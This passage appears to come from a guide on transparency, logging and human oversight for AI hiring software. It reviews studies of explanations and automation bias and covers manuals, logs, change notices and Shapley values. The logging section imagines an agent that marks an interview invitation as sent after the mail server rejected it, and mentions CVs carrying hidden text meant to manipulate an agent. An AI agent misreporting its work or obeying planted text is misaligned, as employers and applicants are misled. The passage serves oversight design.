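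Clear information helps a great deal with most of these tasks. Catching a wrong output is harder, because the recruiter has no sign of which output to doubt. Researchers have tested for years whether an explanation solves this, as developers often hope, and the results are mostly discouraging.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

In the first of their four experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,250 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments, most of them with a model's help. Everyone who had the model saw the same predictions. For some people the model used two features of each apartment and for others it used eight, and half of each group saw the formula while the other half saw only its result. Those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so in one sense they understood it. But they did not follow it more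 closely when following it would have helped. People who saw a formula were also less likely to correct the model on two odd apartments, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, where its price was much too high.

The researchers suspected that the detail had overwhelmed people. In the fourth experiment they added a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the gap between the groups essentially disappeared. So a recruiter who could recompute a twelve-item score on paper might still miss an incorrect score, and a plain warning that a CV is unusual might help more than the formula.

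*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts* (2020) tested explanations against a tougher baseline, in which people saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence figure. Other groups saw an explanation as well. About 100 participants in each condition judged beer reviews, book reviews and questions from a law-school admission test. On beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84 per cent of the time and people alone 82 per cent. People who saw the recommendation and confidence figure reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw the words behind the recommendation reached 88 per cent. Explanations brought no significant gain on any task, even when a person had written them. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, but on book reviews it helped somewhat even when the AI was wrong.

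These participants were online workers, but professionals may not do much better. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial, published in 2023, in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of respiratory failure, some with predictions from a deliberately biased model. Their accuracy without AI was 73 per cent. The biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when the clinicians also saw image-based explanations, and the difference between those two drops could easily be chance. The explanations exposed the model's fault by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but the clinicians' accuracy still did not recover.

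#### What the newer studies add

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles on classification tasks, with 7,706 participants. Adding explanations to AI advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If reviewers average 80 per cent correct, with a standard deviation of ten points, that is about one more correct decision in a hundred. The gain was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people given no advice by 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

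One of the better experiments in the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* fits this pattern. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, then with a map of the image areas that influenced the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction. With the map, it was 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain.

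Language models make the question more urgent because they usually justify their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions each, with answers from a fictional language model. They varied whether the answer was right, whether a paragraph of supporting detail followed it, and whether it came with links to sources. The supporting detail gave an argument for the answer but did not necessarily explain how the model had reached it.

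The paragraph raised participants' accuracy from 67.2 to 78.2 per cent when the answer was right, but lowered it from 21.8 to 17.2 per cent when the answer was wrong. With wrong answers, participants' average confidence also rose from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65 to 28 per cent.

Participants did better with links and no paragraph, getting 31.8 per cent right when the model was wrong, even though fewer than three in ten clicked on a link. People also relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, although only three of the twelve wrong explanations did. The study deliberately used questions that most people get wrong, and a recruiter with the CV at hand might have an easier task. Still, the finding suggests a cheap way to improve the hiring product, by linking each statement in a summary to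 the passage of the application that supports it.

The best recent evidence in favour of explanations is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, now an old model. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

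Their figures on errors do not support this very well. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists with the step-by-step reasoning followed the diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time, against 30.6 per cent for those with the plain output. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was not significant in the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. That restriction also removes the cases where the format could matter most. Radiologists did worst with a list of five possible diagnoses, following a wrong first suggestion 63 to 80 per cent of the time.

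#### Over-reliance, and what reduces it

In the AI Act, "automation bias" means the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that shows how strong it can be. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

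General training in AI does not remove the problem either. The 44 physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had all completed 20 hours of it, including practice in evaluating AI output critically. Half received ChatGPT's ordinary advice on six cases, and the other half received advice with errors planted in three of them. The second group scored 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. The training may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

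A follow-up trial had a more encouraging result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians advice from a newer ChatGPT model, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The researchers produced these ratings by averaging across three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

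Like the note about odd apartments, the traffic light showed people where to look without explaining the model. No experiment here compares such warnings directly with explanations, but a vendor with money for only one new feature should probably try the warning first. The vendor will still need to explain individual scores for the HR officer who has to give reasons, and those explanations can serve that purpose even if they never help a recruiter catch an error.

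### Why the overall score is misleading

In a hypothetical test of its explanation screen, the vendor uses 200 outputs, of which 160 are right and 40 wrong. One group of reviewers sees only the outputs, and a similar group also sees the explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 160) | 150 | 152 |
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 40) | 12 | 8 |
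| Correct decisions (of 200) | 162 (81%) | 160 (80%) |
| Wrong outputs that got through | 28 | 32 |

The overall scores are almost the same, but the share of errors caught has fallen from 30 to 20 per cent. A reviewer who accepted all 200 outputs unread would also make 160 correct decisions, so a score of 80 per cent is no evidence of oversight. If confidence rose as it did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the version that let more errors through would score higher in a satisfaction survey. The vendor has to report both rates, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting every output.

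Forty wrong outputs are too few to prove that the explanations did harm. The difference between 12 and 8 errors caught could well be luck, and reliably detecting a real fall from 30 to 20 per cent would take roughly 290 judgements of wrong outputs in each group. But the test is enough to show that oversight is weak. With 12 errors caught out of 40, the true detection rate is probably between 18 and 45 per cent, so even at the top of that range reviewers miss more than half.

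Whether that is acceptable depends on how many errors the software makes. If the employer receives 5,000 applications a year and the software misreads 2 per cent of them, reviewers who catch 30 per cent of the errors will leave 70 applicants with a wrong score. That figure is more useful to the employer than a statement that the system "supports human oversight", because the employer can decide whether it could defend that many errors.

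### Running an acceptance test

Medicine manufacturers already have to test whether people understand their leaflets. *User test*, a presentation by Sherwood, an assessor at the Swedish medicines agency, quotes the EU rule that a leaflet must reflect consultations with target patient groups, and describes a study of whether users can find the information, understand it and act on it. In Croatia, HALMED's *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* require at least 90 per cent of literate adults to find the information and 90 per cent of those to show that they understand it, which in practice means 16 out of 20 participants. The British *User Testing Policy on Patient Information Leaflets for Parallel Importers* requires open questions that put the participant in a scenario without leading them to the answer. Each question has to pass separately, so good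 results on storage cannot make up for bad results on overdoses.

AI regulation is moving in the same direction, at least for medical devices. The US FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, has one appendix on designing for transparency and another on evaluating usability.

The hiring vendor could adapt the method as follows:

1. Describe the intended reader, for example a recruiter with one year's experience who has taken the vendor's three-hour course and knows no statistics.
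2. Find about 20 such people who have never worked on the product, and give them only what a customer would get.
3. Ask scenario questions for each task, and fix a pass mark for each question in advance. People in other roles need their own questions.
4. For the task of catching errors, collect real past applications and plant mistakes in some of the scores and summaries. Assign reviewers at random to see the output alone or the output with its explanation, and have a third group work without the system.
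5. Record how many right outputs each group accepted, how many wrong ones it rejected, how long it took and how confident people were.
6. Note the version tested, and repeat the affected parts when the model or the screen changes.

The planted mistakes must be ones that anybody can verify from the applicant's file, such as the software missing a forklift licence listed on page two or a summary omitting a degree. A score that is too low isn't a usable error, because nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job. Unfairness is harder to test this way because, as Langer and colleagues point out, there are several definitions of fairness and no system can satisfy all of them at once. A pattern against older applicants would also show up only in statistics across many applications.

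The test makes the product look better than it is, because reviewers know they are being tested and see errors far more often than they would at work. A recruiter who has seen 200 sensible scores in a row will probably stop looking for errors. A sample of 20 people can reveal a bad manual but is too small to confirm that a manual is good, because if 16 of them pass, the true pass rate could still be about 60 per cent.

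When reviewers miss too many errors, changing the software or the review process is usually a better remedy than rewriting the manual. The software can be set to withhold a score when it has processed only part of a CV. The employer can have recruiters record their own judgement before they see the score. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who estimated a price before seeing the model corrected its mistakes better than participants in their earlier experiments, though they suggest the early estimate only as a possible explanation. If nothing reduces the missed errors enough, the employer should stop counting human review as a safeguard for this use.

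### Whose staff, and whose burden

A developer can object that comprehension depends on people it did not hire. If the employer assigns oversight to an untrained temp, even the best instructions will fail, and blaming the developer seems unfair. The evidence partly supports this objection. In the mammogram study, experience reduced the effect of bad suggestions. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, level of training was strongly associated with protection against automation bias, though the sample is too small to measure the strength of that association precisely.

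The vendor should state the level of skill and training it expects of readers, and test with a panel of people at that level. The AI Act already requires the deployer to choose competent, trained people and the provider to deliver a system that such people can oversee. Similarly, a medicine manufacturer is not responsible for every patient who can't read, but literate adults must be able to understand its leaflet. If the vendor's panel passes and the employer's recruiters then fail the same questions, the employer has to train them or choose others. If the panel fails, training the recruiters to the stated level would not have fixed the problem.

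Cost is a more serious objection. Langer and colleagues contrast checklists, which are cheap but may certify oversight that does not work, with experiments, which need specialists and may not carry over from one workplace to another. They suggest using both, with experiments where a checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant. The costs look manageable for the hiring vendor. Having twenty people answer questions for two hours takes 40 hours, plus preparation, and the vendor can share the result with every customer. The experiment on catching errors costs more and is worth running mainly where the employer relies on recruiters to stop mistakes. A small employer could then check a few dozen of its own applications to see whether the vendor's result holds for them.

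A vendor could still cheat by choosing a convenient reader. A manual that only a statistician can follow will pass if the panel consists of statisticians, so the stated reader has to resemble the people who will use the system. The employer should check how the vendor describes the reader before it looks at the pass rate.

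## Write the instructions, keep the logs and announce changes

The vendor has to write a manual before a panel of recruiters can show whether it fails. Most of the manual should describe how the software behaves: what it is for, where it goes wrong, how often and for whom. The vendor can find this out by running the software and counting its errors, so the language model's complexity doesn't justify leaving the manual empty.

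### Useful entries and empty ones

An entry is uninformative if every competitor could use it unchanged. For example, "AI can make mistakes" is true of all hiring software, and reading it would not change what any recruiter does. The invented entries below cover the items a developer can always supply, including most of those listed in Article 13(3) of the AI Act.

| Item | Empty entry | Useful entry |
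|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | "Helps teams find the best talent" | Ranks applications for warehouse and driving jobs, for a recruiter who then reads each one |
| Excluded uses | "Do not use unlawfully" | Promotions and dismissals. We have not tested the score on existing staff |
| Test results | "Over 90% accurate" | In 300 German applications from 2026, 12 summaries left out a licence or degree |
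| Results by group | "Tested for bias" | Share of applicants scoring 70 or more, by sex and age band, with the number of people in each |
| Known failures | "AI can make mistakes" | In two-column CVs, the software may attach a job to the wrong dates. Look for overlapping jobs |
| Input requirements | "Supports common formats" | PDF or Word, up to ten pages. The software ignores everything after page ten |
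| Oversight | "A human should review results" | Before rejecting anyone, compare the licences in the CV with those on the score screen. Allow four minutes |
| Logs | "Full audit trail" | One record per score. Your administrator can export it by application number without our help |
| Changes | "We continuously improve our models" | Version 2.4 replaces 2.3 on 1 March. You can keep 2.3 until 1 June |

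Sales staff tend to resist the list of excluded uses, because each exclusion may lose the vendor a sale. A workable rule is to exclude whatever the vendor has not tested and to give that as the reason. An employer that wants to score supervisors can then run its own test. If the vendor has already tested the score on supervisors and found it useless, the manual should include that result so that the employer doesn't have to repeat the test.

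The list of known failures is most useful when each entry describes a sign of the failure that a recruiter can see. The vendor's support desk probably has better material for the list than the engineers do, because customers report the failures that matter to them. Input requirements are often better shown in the software than in the manual. A recruiter who sees "pages 11 to 14 not read" beside a score doesn't have to remember the page limit.

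appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* divides the contents of the instructions into general information, which may stay the same for years, and information specific to the current model. Purpose and input format belong to the general part, while accuracy, risks, results by group and oversight measures belong to the model-specific part. The division is useful for planning, because a vendor that retrains every January has to redo the whole model-specific part every January. The guide also matches the items to engineering tools that collect the information along the way. Software that tracks experiments, for instance, already stores the accuracy figures, and versioned datasets document what the developer used for training.

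Some of what these tools collect is of no use to a recruiter. One example is the record of the model's architecture and hyperparameters (settings that engineers choose before training), which an auditor might want and which the guide counts as transparency about the system's characteristics. The guide warns that the instructions and the technical file for authorities overlap but have different readers. A vendor that exports the instructions from the technical file will therefore probably produce a manual that few recruiters can follow.

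### Performance figures need their conditions

Suppose the hiring software also checks uploaded certificates and flags those it takes to be forged. The manual gives a sensitivity of 90 per cent, meaning that the software flags 90 of every 100 forged certificates, and a specificity of 90 per cent, meaning that it leaves 90 of every 100 genuine ones alone. A recruiter sees a flag and wants to know how likely it is to be right. These two figures cannot answer that question, because the answer also depends on how many certificates are forged:

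*share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × share forged) ÷ (sensitivity × share forged + (1 − specificity) × share genuine)*

| Out of 1,000 certificates | Half are forged | 5% are forged |
|---|---|---|
| Forged and flagged | 450 of 500 | 45 of 50 |
| Genuine but flagged | 50 of 500 | 95 of 950 |
| All flags | 500 | 140 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 32% |

The software is the same in both columns and classifies 90 per cent of certificates correctly in each. But an employer in the second column that treats a flag as proof will wrongly accuse two out of every three applicants it confronts. For nine in ten flags to be correct at that employer, the vendor would have to reduce the share of genuine certificates that the software flags from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

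The vendor may have reached the flattering figure honestly. Forgeries are rare, so a tester who wants enough of them for a reliable test has good reason to build a collection in which half the certificates are forged. The manual has to disclose that share. Since most employers don't know how many of their applicants submit forged certificates, it should also show what share of flags are right at several rates of forgery: 8 per cent if one certificate in a hundred is forged, 32 per cent if five are, and 69 per cent if twenty are.

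The same problem affects any confidence figure on the screen. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* includes a check for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence scores match its actual performance. If the vendor calibrated the certificate checker on the half-forged collection, only a third of the certificates marked "90% likely to be forged" at the second employer will be forged. Because calibration depends on the forgery rate, the vendor should either adjust the figure to each customer's rate or leave it off the screen.

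Sensitivity and specificity can themselves change as forgers improve, or when applicants send phone photographs, which are harder to check than original PDFs. An average can also hide a high error rate for one group. If 13 per cent of genuine certificates come from abroad and the software wrongly flags 30 per cent of those but only 7 per cent of domestic ones, its overall specificity is still 90 per cent. An applicant with a genuine foreign certificate would be more than four times as likely to be accused of forgery as one with a genuine domestic certificate, and an employer needs to know that before buying the software.

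The size of the test also matters. If the software caught 90 of the 100 forgeries in the vendor's test, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 82 to 95 per cent. For a group with only ten forgeries in the test, the range would be so wide that the vendor should report the count instead of a percentage.

### How good published documentation is

The vendor's manual for a product can only be as good as the vendor's knowledge of the language model inside it. The broadest measure of what model developers publish is an annual index of 100 indicators, each a question about a company and its main model. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies. Seven reported on themselves, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six.

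The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. The top group, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, averaged 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15.

The average had been 58 a year earlier, and Wan and colleagues describe the fall as a deterioration. They are probably partly right. The newly added companies cannot explain all of the fall, because Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, and AI21 Labs stopped publishing the training compute and energy figures it had disclosed in 2024. But the researchers also rewrote many of the questions between the two editions, so some of the fall may reflect a harder test. Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between two and six points, which is too little to show that they became more secretive.

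A company that licenses a model should look past the total to the individual indicators. Of the 100, 34 concern how the developer built the model, including its water consumption and its organisation chart. A developer could lose all of those points and still tell its customers everything they need. The hiring vendor would care far more about whether the developer publishes:

- a protocol for numbering and retiring versions;
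- a change log;
- documentation for responsible use;
- the system prompt;
- the safeguards available to companies that build on the model.

The index covers only public disclosure, and developers may give paying customers more information under contract. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored considerably higher. Their customers' demands may well be the reason, but there were only four such companies, too few to show it.

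Most developers report extensive evaluations, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, and such overlap can inflate the scores. The hiring vendor should therefore test summaries on applications that have never been online, either real ones used with the applicants' permission or invented CVs, and print those results instead of the developer's benchmark scores. Because model cards have the gaps described earlier, the vendor can use the developer's card as a starting point for its manual but not as a replacement.

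### The American rule on source attributes

The United States has tried making developers show documentation to the people who use the tools. Hospitals need certified record software to take part in certain Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, any certified software that came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis warning, has had to offer its users 31 facts about that tool. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification, calls these facts "source attributes".

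HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists many of these attributes, including the tool's developer and funding source, its output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, its training and test data, and whether it uses demographic data. Developers had to give users access to a plain-language description, directly on the screen or through a link. They also had to manage the tool's risks and keep the information up to date. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes, which can reveal that a tool may produce biased conclusions, to a nutrition label.

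In its leaflet *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC urged clinicians to tell their managers and suppliers to "show me the source attributes!" A year later, it proposed abolishing these attributes, saying in the Federal Register (2025) that it had no publicly available evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened one. ONC had estimated that transparency would save up to $3 billion over ten years by helping hospitals choose better sepsis tools, but it had found no sign of those savings. It also accepted the industry's complaint that the rule burdened certified software but not similar products from other technology companies.

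This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because hospitals don't normally publish records of who clicked on what, and the attributes had been available for less than a year. The claim that clinicians lacked the time and training to read them came to ONC from software developers, who bore the cost of the rule. However, *ONC HTI-1*, a guide for institutions, includes the attributes in its checklist for accepting new clinical AI tools, and reports that the rule led several large academic medical centres to adopt model cards for tools they had built themselves. That shows that some institutions used the format, but not that it helped any of them make a better choice. The record software could have counted how often anyone opened an attribute. A vendor that wants to know whether customers use its documentation should build in such a counter from the start.

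ONC finalised the repeal on 26 October 2026, and the requirement ends on 28 December. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven. ONC had proposed removing 34, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The final rule still removes the attributes, along with the duties to manage risks and to keep reviewing them, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

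Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that bedside clinicians were never the main readers of the attributes, which served the hospital staff who buy tools, approve them and monitor their safety. The certification criterion supports their argument, because it requires only that "a limited set of identified users" be able to switch a tool on (ONC, *Decision support interventions*, 2025). Those users decide whether a sepsis warning reaches everyone else, and they have more time to read than a nurse on a night shift.

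The hiring vendor can avoid the same mismatch by writing for two readers. The head of recruitment, who decides whether to buy, needs the test results and excluded uses in a document that may run to twenty pages. The recruiter needs three or four warnings that appear on the screen when they apply.

### What to log

A manual describes how the software usually behaves, while a log records what it did in a particular case. For the score, each record needs the application number, the time, the model version, the applicant's uploaded file, the data the software extracted from it, the score and the cut-off in force. The extracted data are easy to forget, but if the software read "forklift licence" as "fork lift service", only the extracted text would explain why the score looks wrong when the uploaded file looks fine.

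The record should also show what happened after the score appeared: whether the recruiter opened the application, for how long, what they decided and, if they overrode the score, why. Nonalgorithmic gives hospitals the same advice and illustrates it with a Medicare pilot in which AI reviews requests for treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and the total rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed the rest, which means they approved more than half of what the AI had not. This shows how much the outcome depended on the review, though it is not an error rate, because the system may have been right to refer some doubtful cases to clinicians. The figures are public only because somebody kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued to get them.

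A vendor can test its log by picking an old score at random and trying to reproduce it. Using the stored version and data, a simple scoring model should give the same number. A language model may produce a different summary of the same CV each time, so the log has to contain the summary the recruiter saw.

Agents need much longer logs. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses its next step and carries it out with tools such as email or a calendar. Suppose the vendor adds one that invites applicants to interviews. Applicant 5210 never receives an invitation, although the system lists her as "contacted". It turns out that the agent wrote the email, the mail server rejected it, and the agent marked the task as done. A log of the agent's final report would only repeat the mistake. To find it, the compliance officer needs a record of:

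- the task, the system prompt and the versions of the model and the tools;
- every call to a tool, with the exact input, the reply and any error;
- every document the agent read, since a CV can contain hidden text written to manipulate it;
- the account and permissions it used, and any approval a person gave;
- an identifier that links all the steps of one task, including those it passed to other agents.

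The software around the agent should write this record, because an agent that misreports its work will also misreport it in a log it writes itself. The vendor can add the model's reasoning text, which often gives useful leads, but should not treat it as a reliable account of why the agent acted.

Logs are also evidence, and the party holding them may have a reason to alter them. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* therefore calls for tamper-evident logs. One common method adds to each record a short code computed from its contents and from the code of the record before it. If someone later changes a record, the codes from that point on no longer match. An outsider who has kept a copy of the latest code can detect the change even if the vendor recomputes the codes.

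Full logs create a privacy risk because they contain applicants' CVs and record recruiters' working habits. Colorado's three-year minimum for keeping records also limits how soon a vendor that sells there can delete them. The vendor can limit this risk by restricting who may open the logs and by setting a deletion date. Replacing the CVs with summaries would bring little benefit and would make it impossible to reproduce a score.

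### Announcing changes

The employer learns how the software behaves partly by using it, and an update can make that experience less useful. Suppose the vendor switches to a newer language model, and both the old and the new one summarise 900 of 1,000 test applications correctly. If the two models share only 40 of their 100 mistakes, the new one gets 60 applications wrong that the old one got right. Recruiters who had learned to look out for missing foreign degrees would now face new kinds of errors, even though a release note reading "accuracy unchanged" would be true.

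Cut-offs make small changes matter even more. If a retrained scoring model marks everyone two points lower, the ranking stays the same and so does every measure of its quality. But an employer that rejects everyone below 70 will now reject applicants who would have scored 70 or 71 before. With 5,000 applications a year, that could easily be 200 people.

A useful change notice should therefore include, along with the new average, results for both versions on the same applications, the number of individual results that changed, any shift in the scores, and the differences by group. It should also list the entries in the manual that are no longer correct and recommend a new cut-off if the old one now means something different. Few employers will read such a notice every week, so the vendor can reserve the full version for changes that affect outputs and put the rest in a public change log. A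 security fix cannot wait for a notice period, so the vendor can install it at once and tell customers the same day.

The vendor depends in turn on the developer of its language model. Developers often offer both a general name, which always leads to the newest version, and a dated name for one fixed version. The vendor should use the fixed version, because with the general name its summaries may change before it has tested the new version. Developers eventually retire fixed versions, so the vendor should ask about the retirement policy before it builds the product. If the developer gives 60 days' notice and the vendor needs 45 to retest, the employer has 15 days left, which is probably too short to run its own check.

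A model may behave differently under the same name. One of Wan and colleagues' indicators is whether a developer discloses the quantisation of the model it serves. Quantisation means storing the parameters less precisely to save memory and money, which can alter some outputs. The vendor can check for unannounced changes by running the same 100 applications through the system every week. The scoring model should give identical results each time, but the vendor has to know how much the language model's summaries normally vary before it can recognise an unusual week.

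This check will miss changes in the applicants. If the employer starts advertising in Poland, the software may receive kinds of certificate that the vendor never tested it on, even though the model hasn't changed. Engineers call this drift, and detect it by comparing incoming data with the data used in testing. The employer usually knows about a new advertising campaign weeks before its effects appear in the data. The manual should therefore list the changes on the employer's side that call for a new test, and say whom to tell at the vendor.

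## Explain the outputs of scoring and classification models

The log can record that version 2.3 gave application 4127 a score of 62, but the HR officer who answers the applicant also has to explain why. If a model turns a table of facts about a person into a score or a category, the vendor can make it simple enough for people to read. Alternatively, the vendor can build a more complicated model and use other software to explain each score afterwards. Engineers call this a post-hoc explanation.

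### Try a readable model first

A scorecard adds up points, like the twelve-item score with its 8 points for a forklift licence. A small decision tree asks a few yes-or-no questions in turn. A generalised additive model is a scorecard in which each item follows a curve, so that experience can earn many points in the first three years and few after that:

*score = constant + f₁(experience) + f₂(test result) + … + f₁₂(last item)*

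The vendor can print all twelve curves in the manual, and the HR officer can read the applicant's points off them. *FlagGAM* (2026) lists several recent ways to learn such curves, including the explainable boosting machine, which builds them from small decision trees. Gradient boosting, for which many engineers use the program XGBoost, is the main unreadable alternative for data in tables. It also uses decision trees, adding up hundreds that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, so nobody can follow the sum even though anyone can follow a single tree.

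*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. A post-hoc explanation simplifies the model, so it must be wrong somewhere, and the applicant cannot tell where. A scorecard avoids this problem because its calculation is the explanation. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people never try to build an interpretable model, and that high-stakes decisions probably never need a black box.

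The usual objection to readable models, that they are less accurate, is weaker for tabular data. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) note in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that complex models such as deep neural networks often do better than simple ones. But according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), on tabular data boosted trees generally beat deep networks, and additive models can compete with neural networks, particularly when the dataset is small.

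Recent comparisons show little or no accuracy gap between interpretable models and boosted trees. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the explainable boosting machine as about as accurate as XGBoost. In *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025), a network that keeps each feature's separate effect visible performed about as well as its black-box counterpart. The interpretable network in *XNNTab* (2025) matched XGBoost on two datasets and fell slightly behind on three. It beat older interpretable models on nearly all of them, so the simplest models, such as scorecards, probably trailed XGBoost by more. Papers that introduce a new model tend to show it at its best, but these results don't suggest a large loss of accuracy.

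*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, performed best at predicting numbers. Methods that aim for the sparsest possible model took much longer to train, but the vendor only has to do this once, and it doesn't slow down the recruiter's daily work.

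In hiring, a small loss of accuracy also matters less than it sounds. The vendor trained its model on past hiring records, so a more accurate model matches past recruiters' decisions more closely. Losing one percentage point of this accuracy seems acceptable in exchange for reasons that the HR officer can check on paper. The vendor can measure the actual loss by training a scorecard, an additive model and boosted trees on the same records and comparing them on records it held back.

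A model that is readable with twelve curves stops being readable with three hundred. Even a readable model won't show that the software misread a CV, and the apartment experiment suggests it may not help a recruiter catch wrong scores.

### Three kinds of post-hoc explanation

*Shapley values* divide the gap between an applicant's score and the average score of some reference group among the applicant's features. The calculation comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For the hiring software, start with the group's average score. Give every member the applicant's experience, leave their other data alone, score them all again and note how far the average moves. Then add the next feature, and continue until everyone has the applicant's complete data. How far the average moves for each feature depends on the order, so its contribution is the mean over all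 possible orders:

*contribution of j = sum over all J of [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(J with j) − v(J) ]*

Here *d* is the number of features, *J* is any set of features without *j*, and |*J*| is the size of that set. *v(J)* is the group's average score when everyone in it is given the applicant's values for the features in *J*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *J* come before *j*. With twelve features there are 4,096 sets to evaluate, so SHAP, the usual software for this, often estimates the result from a sample. An employer can use Shapley values to see which features moved this applicant's score away from the group's average.

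A *local surrogate* is a simple formula that imitates the model near one applicant. LIME, the best-known program of this kind, makes many altered copies of the application, has the model score them, and fits a short formula to the scores, giving the closest copies the most weight. It looks for the formula with the smallest value of:

*sum over copies of [ closeness × (model's score − formula's score)² ] + penalty for a long formula*

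For applicants similar to applicant 4127, the formula might add about 3 points for each extra year of experience. It describes only the effect of small changes to that applicant's data. It also depends on how widely the copies vary, and a second run can give a different formula because LIME generates the copies at random.

A *counterfactual explanation* is the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. For applicant 4127, that could be a forklift licence. This kind of explanation needs no reference group, but someone has to decide what counts as small, for instance whether a licence is a smaller change than two years' experience. There are usually many possible explanations. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) found more than 100 for each person in a well-known German credit dataset. The HR officer should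 use only changes that the applicant could make, which excludes a lower age.

A counterfactual is usually the best choice for a letter to a rejected applicant, because it is easy to understand and the employer can verify it by scoring the changed application. Shapley values better suit a reviewer who needs the "principal factors" mentioned in Colorado's law. Surrogates mostly help the vendor's engineers look for faults.

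### One applicant, two rankings

Suppose a scoring model uses only experience (A) and a test result (B), and gives an applicant a score of 66. The vendor computes Shapley values twice, first with all applicants as the baseline and then with only applicants who already work in a warehouse.

| | All applicants | Warehouse workers |
|---|---|---|
| Group's average score | 40 | 52 |
| Average with the applicant's experience (A) | 50 | 54 |
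| Average with the applicant's test result (B) | 46 | 60 |
| Applicant's score (both) | 66 | 66 |
| **Contribution of experience** | **15** | **4** |
| **Contribution of test result** | **11** | **10** |

Two features can be added in only two orders. When the comparison is with all applicants, experience adds 10 points if it comes first (from 40 to 50) and 20 if it comes second (from 46 to 66), an average of 15. The test result adds 6 or 16, an average of 11. The two contributions add up to 26, the gap between 40 and 66. When the comparison is with warehouse workers, experience adds 2 or 6 and the test result adds 8 or 12. The averages are 4 and 10, which add up to the gap of 14.

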